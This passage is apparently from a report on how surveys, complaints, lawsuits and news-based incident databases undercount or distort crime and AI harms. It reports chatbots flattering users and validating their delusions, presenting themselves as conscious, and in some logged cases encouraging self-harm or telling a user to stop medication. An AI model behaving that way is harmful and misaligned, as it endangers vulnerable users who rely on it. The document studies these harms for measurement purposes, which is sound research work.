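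This was a simulation, so it does not show that PredPol had these effects in Oakland. Drug use is also an imperfect comparison for drug crime, since the police also record dealing, which may be more concentrated. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, because an algorithm given only police records cannot distinguish a district with little drug crime from one with few patrols.

### Violence in England and Wales

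Police records and victim surveys can disagree even about whether crime is rising. In the victim survey for England and Wales, the estimated number of violent crimes fell from about 2.1 million in 2010/11 to 1.0 million in 2022/23. The police count was roughly flat until 2014 and then mostly rose, matching the survey in 2017/18 and reaching 2.1 million in 2022/23.

Part of the gap comes from differences in definition. The police figure includes about 709,000 cases of stalking and harassment, for example, which the survey's main estimate leaves out. Francis and Walby therefore compared only the types of assault that both sources cover, and counted only the survey crimes that victims said the police knew about. Even so, between 2013/14 and 2022/23, the police count rose from about 551,000 to 1,293,000, while the survey estimate fell from about 849,000 to 408,000.

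Better recording explains some of the rise. In early 2014, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from the police figures over doubts about their accuracy. Later that year, inspectors found that the police had recorded only about 80% of the crimes they should have, and only 67% of the violent crimes. The figures are still official statistics but are no longer accredited, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *SPA Freedom of Information response on accredited crime statistics* (2024), and they had not regained accreditation when the UK Data Service (2026) described the case.

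Recording has improved since then, and a 2024 review put its accuracy at about 92% for crime as a whole. If recording of violence improved from 67% to 92%, the count would have risen by 37% with no increase in violence, but it rose by 135%. In 2015 the police also had to start counting reports from professionals such as doctors without the victim's confirmation, but this probably added only a little more.

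The survey has problems too. In 2022/23, the police recorded 3.17 violent crimes for every one that the survey estimated they knew about. Either the survey misses many crimes that the police see, or the two sets of offences still don't match. Leaving out children explains little of the gap, since adding 10- to 15-year-olds would raise the survey's count of crimes known to the police by at most about 6%. Francis and Walby conclude that the survey has always underestimated violence, and that better police data has now made this visible.

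They also think that falling response rates may explain much of the recent decline in the survey's estimate. About 73% of the people selected took part before 2017/18, but only 42% did in 2022/23. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, was concerned enough to ask for the suspension of the survey's quality mark in July 2022. The regulator restored it from October 2024 (Humpherson, 2024, *Accreditation of the estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales*).

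The decision drew on a review that found the survey's quality was about the same as before the pandemic. Francis and Walby object that the research behind this finding compared people who answered the door at the first visit with people who answered at a later one, but did not study those who never answered. The objection is a good one, because people who answer at a later visit may be quite different from those who never do.

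The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR statement on statistics from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* calls the survey the best source for long-term trends in the crimes it covers, because changes in reporting and police practice do not affect it. The statement adds that the statisticians weight the answers to correct for uneven response rates. Weighting can only correct for things they know about people who did not respond, such as the type of area they live in, so it cannot correct for distrust of officials or recent experience of violence.

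Still, the falling response rate cannot explain the whole decline, because the survey's estimate of violence fell by a third between 2010/11 and 2017/18, when the response rate was fairly steady for most of the time. The survey's other flaws, such as leaving out people in hostels, lower the estimate every year but distort the trend only if their effect changes. So the earlier fall in violence was probably real, at least among the people the survey covers, but the fall since 2017/18 is much less certain. Francis and Walby call their own estimate of the trend uncertain.

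Francis and Walby's estimate of total violent crime may be too high. Survey respondents said that the police knew about 40.9% of violent crimes, so Francis and Walby divided most of the police count by that share and got 5.2 million violent crimes for 2022/23. The same method gives 3.2 million for the narrower set of assaults. But the 40.9% comes from the survey they criticise. If that survey mainly misses crimes that the police know about, the true share is higher and the total is lower.

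Even if the survey missed none of the unreported assaults, adding its roughly 590,000 to the police count would give a total of about 1.9 million, nearly double the survey's own estimate.

### Crimes that surveys miss

Victim surveys cannot count homicides, because they rely on interviews with victims. They also omit crimes against businesses and give poor estimates of rare crimes, such as those involving firearms, because few people in any sample have experienced one. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends police figures for these crimes.

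Surveys also miss victims who are not in the sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample. The frame consists mainly of ordinary homes, so the survey for England and Wales leaves out people in refuges, hostels, care homes, hospitals and prisons, as well as people staying temporarily with friends. Many of these people probably face more violence than average. The American survey includes some shared housing, such as student dormitories, but excludes prisons, hospitals and military bases.

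About 49% of the Americans selected for the 2024 survey answered it, according to Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*. Lohr notes that the published margins of error account for chance variation in who was selected, but not for the possibility that people who refused had different experiences from people who answered.

People who take part in a victim survey may not disclose what happened to them. A woman whose partner is in the next room, for example, may not want to tell an interviewer that he hits her. The survey for England and Wales therefore has a module in which people type their answers into a computer without the interviewer seeing them. Depending on the study, between two and eight times as many people have reported domestic violence in this module as in response to the face-to-face questions.

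The module also gives a different trend. Between 2013/14 and 2019/20, the number of domestic violence incidents estimated from face-to-face interviews fell from about 528,000 to 212,000, while the number of domestic abuse victims estimated from the module fell only slightly, from about 2.1 million to 2.0 million. The measures differ slightly, since the module also covers threats, stalking and sexual assault. But the main estimate of violence uses only the face-to-face answers, so some of its decline could be specific to that method. The regulator accepts part of this criticism. In *ONS's combined measure of domestic abuse, sexual assault and stalking*, a letter to Walby and Francis about a related measure, Humpherson (2026) agreed that people frequently under-report domestic abuse and sexual assault in face-to-face interviews.

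Victims also have to recognise the event as something the survey covers. A shop worker shoved by a customer may see this as part of the job. The computer module avoids the word "crime", which may be one reason it records more victims. A survey about AI harms would likewise miss people who never learned that AI was involved.

In 2024, a random half of the sample for the US National Crime Victimization Survey answered the new questionnaire and the other half answered the old one, which showed how the questions themselves affect the results. The old questionnaire gave a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, and the new one gave 28.7. The rate for rape and sexual assault was 3.2 with the new questionnaire and 2.0 with the old, while the rate for robbery was 2.2 with both. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the difference was generally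 larger for crimes that more often go unreported. Vehicle theft is an exception, because most victims report it, yet the new questionnaire gave a rate of 8.9 per 1,000 households and the old one gave 6.3. Some of these differences are chance, but anyone who compared the old survey's 2023 figures with the new survey's 2024 figures would have wrongly concluded that crime had risen sharply.

Memory also causes errors. People forget minor crimes and may place an old crime inside the period the survey asks about. Victims of repeated violence often cannot separate one attack from another, so the American survey lets them give a total for a series of similar crimes and counts at most ten. The survey for England and Wales also has a cap, usually between 8 and 12 for violence, so that a few people's answers don't cause large swings between years. A woman whose partner attacks her every week would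 therefore add at most about 12 crimes to the estimate instead of 52. An earlier study by Walby and colleagues found that removing a former cap of five raised the estimate of violent crime by 60%.

Police figures have a similar problem with repeated violence. When a victim is attacked twice a week for three months, the police record one crime if she reports all the attacks together, but 26 if she reports each one as it happens.

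### Where fraud victims complain

An especially large share of fraud goes unreported. The 4.8% complaint rate for mass-market fraud that Mengesha and colleagues cite comes from Keith Anderson's 2021 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*. Anderson used surveys that asked people about their experiences of fraud, so the figure includes victims who never contacted an authority. At that rate, there are about 21 victims for every complaint, compared with about three property crimes for every one reported to the American police.

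When so few victims complain, a small change in their behaviour can look like a large change in fraud. If the share who complain rose from 4.8% to 6%, perhaps because a new website made complaining easier, complaints would increase by 25% with no additional fraud.

The 4,400 complaints the FBI received in 2025 about investment fraud involving AI are therefore surely an undercount of victims, but multiplying them by 21 would not give the true number. Anderson's figure covers many kinds of fraud and includes complaints to other bodies, and someone who has lost their savings is probably more likely to complain than someone who has lost $40 on a fake diet pill. The FBI's count also leaves out victims who complained without realising that the voice or face that persuaded them was synthetic.

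## Reports from users and their families

Unlike a victim survey, a collection of user reports leaves out people who never complained. To report an AI harm, someone has to notice it, blame an AI system for it, find somewhere to report it and be willing to do so.

People who don't know they are using AI will find it hard to notice harms from it. DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 4,000 internet users for a forum of four UK regulators, found that 35% had knowingly used generative AI. Another 40% had used it without realising, mainly through AI answers in search results. Someone misled by one of these answers would probably blame the search engine or a website.

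People who know they have been harmed may still be unsure about the cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, asked about four kinds of online harm, such as fraud and false information. For each kind, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had generated what they saw. Others blame the wrong company. Some complaints to the US government about Elon Musk's xAI concerned cryptocurrency services with a similar name, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*.

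Many people who want to complain never do. In the DRCF survey, only 6% had sought redress (compensation, an apology or a change to the tool) for a problem with a generative AI tool. More than three times as many said they had needed redress but didn't know how to get it or didn't think it was possible. Embarrassment probably stops others, such as people who fell in love with a chatbot.

### Where complaints go

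No single office collects complaints about AI, and people tend to go to whoever might solve their problem, such as a bank that can sometimes recover lost money. Among Americans who had lost money or personal information to a scam of any kind, 58% told their bank or card company and 45% told the online platform, but only 15% told federal law enforcement, according to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*. A count of scams based on federal complaints would miss most of the victims who did report.

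The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps complaints in a database that law enforcement agencies share. In 2025, FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about major AI companies from it. Many were ordinary consumer disputes, such as one from a customer who said they paid $100 a month for a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and could barely use it. But one parent wrote that during a conversation about their son's death, ChatGPT had mentioned making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. FedScoop could not verify the complaints. The FTC does not respond to each one, but it uses them to decide what to investigate.

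Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reports that the FTC received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, when the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some of the 93 concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency alleging that a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. A mother filed one of them, saying that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication.

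Lawsuits over-represent the most severe cases, because suing is expensive and a lawyer needs a serious injury and a company to hold responsible. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions seven more suits, which two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025. The allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide.

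Support groups are open to people who have no legal case and no unpaid refund. The best known is the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit for people who say a chatbot harmed them and for their families. It connects members with researchers, and some of those members have also told their stories to journalists. The same person can therefore appear in a support group's files, an academic study and a newspaper, so adding up the counts from these sources would count some people more than once.

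### The Human Line Project study

The group's website has a form for reporting harm to mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports that arrived between August 2025 and February 2026, 137 from users and 100 from relatives, partners, friends and others. After the researchers removed duplicates, blanks and reports with too little detail, 95 reports from users and 90 from other people remained. This screening removed 31% of the users' reports but only 10% of the other reports.

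Pairs of clinicians decided which features each report described, and another team member settled disagreements. They found delusions, meaning false beliefs held despite contrary evidence, in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). Delusions were often difficult to judge from a short account, and the paired clinicians initially agreed in only 70.8% of cases.

More than half of the 102 people had grandiose beliefs, such as that they had a special mission, and about a third had persecutory ones. Nearly half believed that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102 reports, the chatbot had apparently validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% described isolation, 33.0% a relationship breakdown, 21.1% a hospital admission and 16.8% a job loss. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

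None of these percentages measures how common delusions are among chatbot users. Everyone in the sample had gone to a website about chatbot harm and filled in a form, and the relatives' version listed psychosis and delusions among the harms they could tick. Morrin and colleagues describe the findings as an early signal, like a cluster of volunteered reports to a drug regulator, and say they cannot establish whether the chatbots caused the harm.

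The dates are also hard to interpret. In the 86 reports that said when the harm began, the start dates clustered between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic (ready to flatter and agree), and it extended the chatbot's memory across conversations the same month. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes but note that growing use could also explain the pattern. The timing of the form could explain it too, because people whose problems began in late 2025 had little time to recognise and report them before February. Press coverage may also have added some stimulated reporting.

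### Why users and relatives tell different stories

Users and the people around them described noticeably different harms.

| Feature | Users' own reports | Reports by others | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | +53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | +37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | +28.9 |
| Suspected first episode of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | +27.3 |
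| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | +13.8 |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% | −16.7 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | −45.8 |

Loss of insight means a person no longer recognises that their beliefs may be false or a sign of illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest two reasons why it appears more often in second-hand reports. People who have lost insight may not realise they have anything to report, or relatives may mainly report the more severe and noticeable cases.

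The idea that people without insight don't report their symptoms fits the data well. Someone who writes that they lost touch with reality has usually regained some insight, so first-hand reports should come mostly from people whose worst period is over. Eight users described a recovery, while no relative or friend did. Ongoing symptoms appeared in 24 second-hand reports and six first-hand ones.

The evidence that relatives report more severe cases is mixed. All four suicides came from second-hand reports, but only someone else can report a suicide, so this doesn't show that relatives report more severe cases in general. Relatives also reported somewhat more job losses (20.0% against 13.7%). But hospital admissions were almost equally common in first-hand and second-hand reports, and so were involuntary admissions, with eight in each group. If relatives mainly reported the worst cases, their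 reports should have included more of both kinds of admission.

The largest gaps probably come more from what each person could see and which questions the form included. A wife notices that her husband has stopped seeing his friends, but she may never read his chats. That would explain why relatives often reported isolation and rarely reported that the chatbot had encouraged harm. The form also included a direct question for relatives about whether the person had become isolated, and listed isolation again among the harms they could tick. If users did not get equally direct questions, part of the 53.9-point gap comes from the form.

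The questions on a reporting form can greatly affect the figures. More than half of the users' reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the relatives' reports, but the relatives' form had no question about diagnoses.

The combined figures therefore depend on who wrote in. If users had sent three-quarters of the reports instead of about half, isolation would have appeared in about 44% of all reports instead of 56.8%, even though everyone's experiences were the same.

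### Chat logs from 19 people

Chat logs avoid some of these problems because they record what the user and the chatbot wrote at the time. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others whose stories they had investigated.

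The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were in hard-to-read formats such as images, or showed no evidence of delusions. Because of the last exclusion, the study could not have found people who reported harm but showed no delusions. The sample was also limited to people who still had their logs and would let strangers read them. Only four participants gave their age and gender, and all four were between 30 and 55.

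The 19 logs contained 391,562 messages. An AI model labelled them using 28 categories, and its labels agreed moderately well with human readers' labels on a sample. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of the chatbot messages.

All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but only 16.8% of the first-hand reports to the Human Line Project described a belief in AI consciousness. The samples differ, and Moore and colleagues had selected for delusions, but the contrast suggests that people's own summaries leave out much of what they believed at the time.

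Such a sample is good evidence that something can happen, because the events are in the logs and do not depend on anyone's memory. The researchers checked by hand every message that the AI model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

The logs are much weaker evidence about causes. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, which could mean that romance keeps people talking or that people who talk a lot become romantic. There were also no comparison logs from similar people who came to no harm, and chatbots may flatter them just as often.

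A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), shows how much selection can affect the numbers. It took extracts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the participants' conversations and had various models write new replies. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of cases. When GPT-4o received the same extracts again, its replies did so in 50.3% of cases.

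The researchers expected a drop because they had chosen conversations that went badly. A conversation is more likely to be chosen if it contains an unusually bad reply, and the same model will often give a better reply on another attempt. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-4o wrote only about 64% of the original replies and did not see the earlier parts of long conversations when it generated new ones. Still, estimating GPT-4o's usual behavior from the original replies would probably make it look worse than it is.

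### Harms that the affected person cannot see

People who suffer delusions can look back at their chats, but someone refused a loan by a biased model sees only the refusal. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of men but only 60% of equally creditworthy women. If 1,000 women apply, the bank refuses 400, and 300 of them would have been refused even at the men's rate. The other 100 are refused because of the bias, but none of the 400 can tell which group she is in.

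Most people don't know that such systems exist. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of its use in deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. By contrast, 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, which gets far more press. The survey did not ask whether people had experienced the loan or welfare systems, because respondents would probably find it difficult to say.

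An audit can find this kind of harm without a complaint by running many cases through a system and comparing the results for different groups of people. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program got the gender wrong for 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none of the three was wrong for more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

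Buolamwini and Gebru found the difference by comparing error rates across groups. No single photograph could have revealed it, because any program makes some mistakes. They could test the programs from outside because they knew the right answer for each picture and could use the programs as ordinary customers. A lender's or employer's system is harder to test this way, though auditors can sometimes send in pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name.

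Otherwise, the evidence often has to come from insiders. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that was biased against women, and the public learned of it in 2018 because people who knew the project told Reuters.

Audits also have a selection effect, because they find only the biases that someone decides to test for, and they measure errors rather than harm. *Gender Shades* does not show how many women were harmed by a wrong guess. Its error rates also cannot be used to estimate wrongful arrests, because guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them.

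### Harms that build up slowly

Users can see that they depend on a chatbot, but the dependence may feel like a benefit. Anthropic's researchers found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, which suggests that few would complain at the time.

Dependence on a chatbot can be recorded as a different kind of complaint. After OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o, one user told the FTC that they had been shaking uncontrollably and unable to eat, and that a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. Because the complaint was about losing the model, an official sorting complaints by subject might well file it under poor service, although it is also evidence of how much the user had come to rely on a chatbot.

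Relatives' reports are not much help in identifying compulsive use either. In the Human Line Project study, 20 users described compulsive use, compared with only four of the people writing about someone else. Relatives more often mentioned intensive use, such as all-night sessions, which is easier for them to see than whether a person has tried to stop and failed.

The number of people at risk could be large. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that, in a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support. Most of these people may be well, but if even a small share became dependent, that group would far outnumber the people who have written to the Human Line Project.

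### What a representative sample reports

Researchers can also ask a cross-section of the public about AI harms, as they do in victim surveys about crime. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did this in late 2024. They invited 5,650 people from a randomly selected panel, and 3,513 (62%) took part. They asked participants whether they had experienced any of four online harms that AI might have generated.

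False information was the most commonly reported harm, at 61%, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes, at 58% each, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate, at 39%. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had come across deepfakes. Men reported more of all four harms than women did, possibly because some women protect themselves by posting less online.

These figures measure how many people encountered a harm more than how many were hurt by it. Someone who sees an obvious deepfake and is unaffected counts the same as the person it depicts. The gap can be large for fraud. In AP-NORC's American survey, 58% of adults said they received scam attempts every day, but only 17% said a scammer had ever got money from them. Many of the harms in the UK survey may also not have involved AI, since many respondents were unsure whether they did.

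The DRCF survey of January 2025 came closer to measuring harm. Of the generative AI users who had experienced problems with a tool's output, 11% said the problems had harmed them or someone else. Their examples included being scammed, making mistakes at work because of false information, and being caught using AI for university work where it was not allowed. Enock and Margetts's newer survey covers use, trust and attitudes, but not harms that people have experienced.

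Harms rank very differently in the volunteered reports than in the UK survey. Isolation and delusions are the most common harms in reports to the Human Line Project, and many FTC complaints are about billing and poor service. False information, the most common harm in the survey, is rarely the main subject of either set of reports. The rankings differ partly because the survey did not ask about delusions or dependence, and the Human Line Project asked only about harm to mental health. Neither the survey nor the volunteered reports can show which harm is most common overall.

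But the differences also reflect what prompts people to report. Few people would write to a government agency because a chatbot gave them a wrong date, even if the error caused trouble at work. They are much more likely to report a psychiatric crisis or a charge that a company refuses to refund. User reports therefore over-represent harms that are sudden, severe or expensive and that people can trace to a chatbot they know by name. More than two-thirds of the Human Line Project reports came from North America, and about the same share involved ChatGPT. These figures partly reflect where the group is known and how popular ChatGPT is.

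User reports under-represent small errors, gradual dependence, biased decisions and harms to people who never used the system, such as a job applicant whom a model screened out. They also miss people who can't tell that they are unwell and have nobody to report for them. Of the 90 second-hand reports, 67 came from close relatives or partners and eight from friends. A person who lives alone and has cut off their family because of a delusion is unlikely to appear in first-hand or second-hand reports.

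## Incident databases built from news coverage

News coverage includes some victims whom user reports miss. For example, a job applicant rejected by a model will rarely know enough to complain, but a reporter, lawyer or regulator may still uncover the case. Three public databases collect this coverage: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

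### How the three databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in links, mostly to news articles but also to academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Editors then decide whether a link describes a new incident, adds to a known one or doesn't meet the database's rules. Most contributors read an article about an incident and submit it, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to look for coverage in other languages.

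AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public and has people review them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes harms that stay private or build up slowly.

The OECD's monitor relies on Event Registry, a company that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two out of three articles describe a harm as possible rather than actual,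 the monitor lists a hazard, even if the event first looked like an incident.

Finally, a model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether it belongs with one of them. The OECD says in one place that this process yields about 10 new incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields about 30.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
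| Who finds cases | Contributors and editors | Contributors and editors | Software that searches a news feed |
| Who decides what to include | People | People | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | A sudden event that becomes public | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 2,872 incidents together with the AI Incident Database | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

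The figures for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor come from Mengesha and colleagues. The combined figure comes from *Whose Risks Count?*, which merged all three databases in September 2026 and removed duplicates. Based on that figure, AIAAIC seems to hold more than a thousand incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks, though both collect much the same kind of news. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, but each database must also miss many cases that the other finds.

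### How procedure shapes the count

The OECD monitor lists more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from how each database turns articles into entries, so the monitor has not necessarily found six times as many harms.

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Richards and colleagues, who downloaded the database in March 2025, found that a handful of named contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors.

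With so few people, a change in one person's interests or free time can look like a change in AI harm. If a contributor who follows deepfake scams took a year off, the database would probably show fewer deepfake scams. The database also took in fewer reports overall in 2022, but *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents.

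The OECD monitor does not depend on volunteers, but it can count the same event more than once. Its software collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it will probably treat later articles as a separate event. Many important stories last much longer. If a man dies in March after long conversations with a chatbot, his family sues in August, and the company settles the following January, the monitor could list three incidents for one death. The comparison with similar entries should catch some of these repeats, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many duplicates.

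The monitor's method has also changed. Before November 2024, the OECD classified the news with older machine-learning techniques, and it has been reprocessing the earlier entries with language models. Until it finishes, a graph that spans that date partly reflects the change in method.

*Whose Risks Count?* shows how much cleaning up the entries can shrink the total. The researchers used language models to remove OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and then to group entries about the same incident. This left 6,129 incidents that came from the OECD monitor alone, a third fewer than the 9,218 Mengesha and colleagues had counted some months earlier, although the monitor had kept growing. Some of the missing entries described incidents that the other databases also held, so not all of them were errors.

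The merged collection has 9,001 incidents, including those from the other two databases. It probably still contains duplicates, because the researchers told the model to keep two entries separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident. They chose to risk duplicates rather than erase an incident by wrongly merging two entries.

Entries also differ enormously in how many people they cover. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families lost their children to foster care, and the government resigned. The scandal is one entry in the database. The editors could have made each family a separate incident, but the news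 reports rarely give enough detail for that.

The AI Incident Database's roundup for August to October 2025 includes one entry about a hiring platform that reportedly exposed the data of around 64 million job applicants and another about more than 100,000 chatbot conversations that became publicly searchable. In a count of incidents, each counts as one, the same as a single offensive translation.

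Repeated failures are especially hard to record. A chatbot with millions of users may give thousands of them the same false answer, and nobody could write an entry for each. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to record such cases as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same cause, type of harm and system. This would save the editors work, but an analyst who counted only main entries would not see how often a failure had happened.

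### Famous companies, new stories and visible victims

Even a perfectly run database built from news coverage could contain only what journalists chose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues think an incident is most likely to be included if it is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and if the victim is an articulate English speaker with the means to draw attention to it. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement of how many cases of each kind are included, but other evidence mostly agrees with it.

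Well-known companies dominate the incident counts. *Whose Risks Count?* linked 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of them, and about 140 other companies accounted for the rest. As with OpenAI's high count, the figures cannot show how much of their share is due to fame and how much to size.

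Journalists also move on to new subjects. Chen and colleagues, then students at George Washington University, used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by topic. From 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent topics. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, reports about chatbots, deepfakes and image generators surged. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' attention, but they did not compare the stories with injury records, which would have been a better test.

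More recent changes are equally hard to interpret. TIME reported that incidents of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while incidents involving people's interactions with AI, such as "ChatGPT psychosis", rose. Biased decisions may have become less common, but editors may also have become less likely to cover them, because the tenth story about a biased hiring tool is less interesting than the first and has to compete with stories about chatbot-related deaths.

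TIME also reported that incidents of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The AI Incident Database took in unusually few reports that year, which makes it a poor baseline, although the dip is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Deepfakes are a large part of this category. Voice&Data reported a count by the news site Cybernews, which found that 179 of the 346 incidents recorded for 2025 involved a synthetic voice, video or image of a person.

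Deepfakes are easy to cover in the news because they have a recognisable victim and an article can include the fake itself, such as a video of a politician. Harms spread thinly over a whole society have neither advantage. The AI Incident Database has an entry on claims that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, but Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed. They call such incidents among the most pressing to identify and the most difficult to compare with others.

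### Shares of the news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports in the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

A theme's share of reports can shrink while the number of reports about it grows. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 reports in one year and 150 of 3,000 two years later, its share halves from 10% to 5%, although the number of privacy reports rises by half. A large increase in deepfake stories could therefore make every other theme appear to decline.

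The total number of incidents has a similar problem. In a presentation on the monitor's data, the OECD said that reported incidents were rising but remained a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. Wider use of AI or greater press interest could explain this pattern, and the stable share is a good reason not to treat the rising count as evidence that AI is getting more dangerous.

### Countries, languages and politics

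The mix of harms in the news also depends on the newspaper's country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of three categories. One article could mention several.

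| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

In Britain and Australia, malicious use was the most common of the three, while in the United States and South Africa it came well behind social, economic and environmental harm. Nearly two-thirds of the articles in this sample came from American outlets. The articles are about risks, many of them possible future ones, so the percentages do not apply directly to incident databases. But a database that draws mostly on American news will tend to reflect American priorities.

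Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions received the least attention, appearing in 9.3% of articles. The sample ended in October 2024, before most coverage of chatbots and delusions. If Allaham and colleagues repeated the study today, this category would probably rank higher, even if people had been growing dependent on chatbots all along.

Political leaning made as much difference as nationality. Among American outlets, right-wing ones mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets also wrote more about malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and less about social, economic and environmental harm (25.7% against 36.7%). The figures for the right are less certain because right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles.

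Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets also meant different things by discrimination. Outlets on the right complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured left-wing views. Outlets on the left covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. Two newspapers could publish the same number of articles about AI discrimination without covering any of the same harms, and a database that counted them under one heading would hide this.

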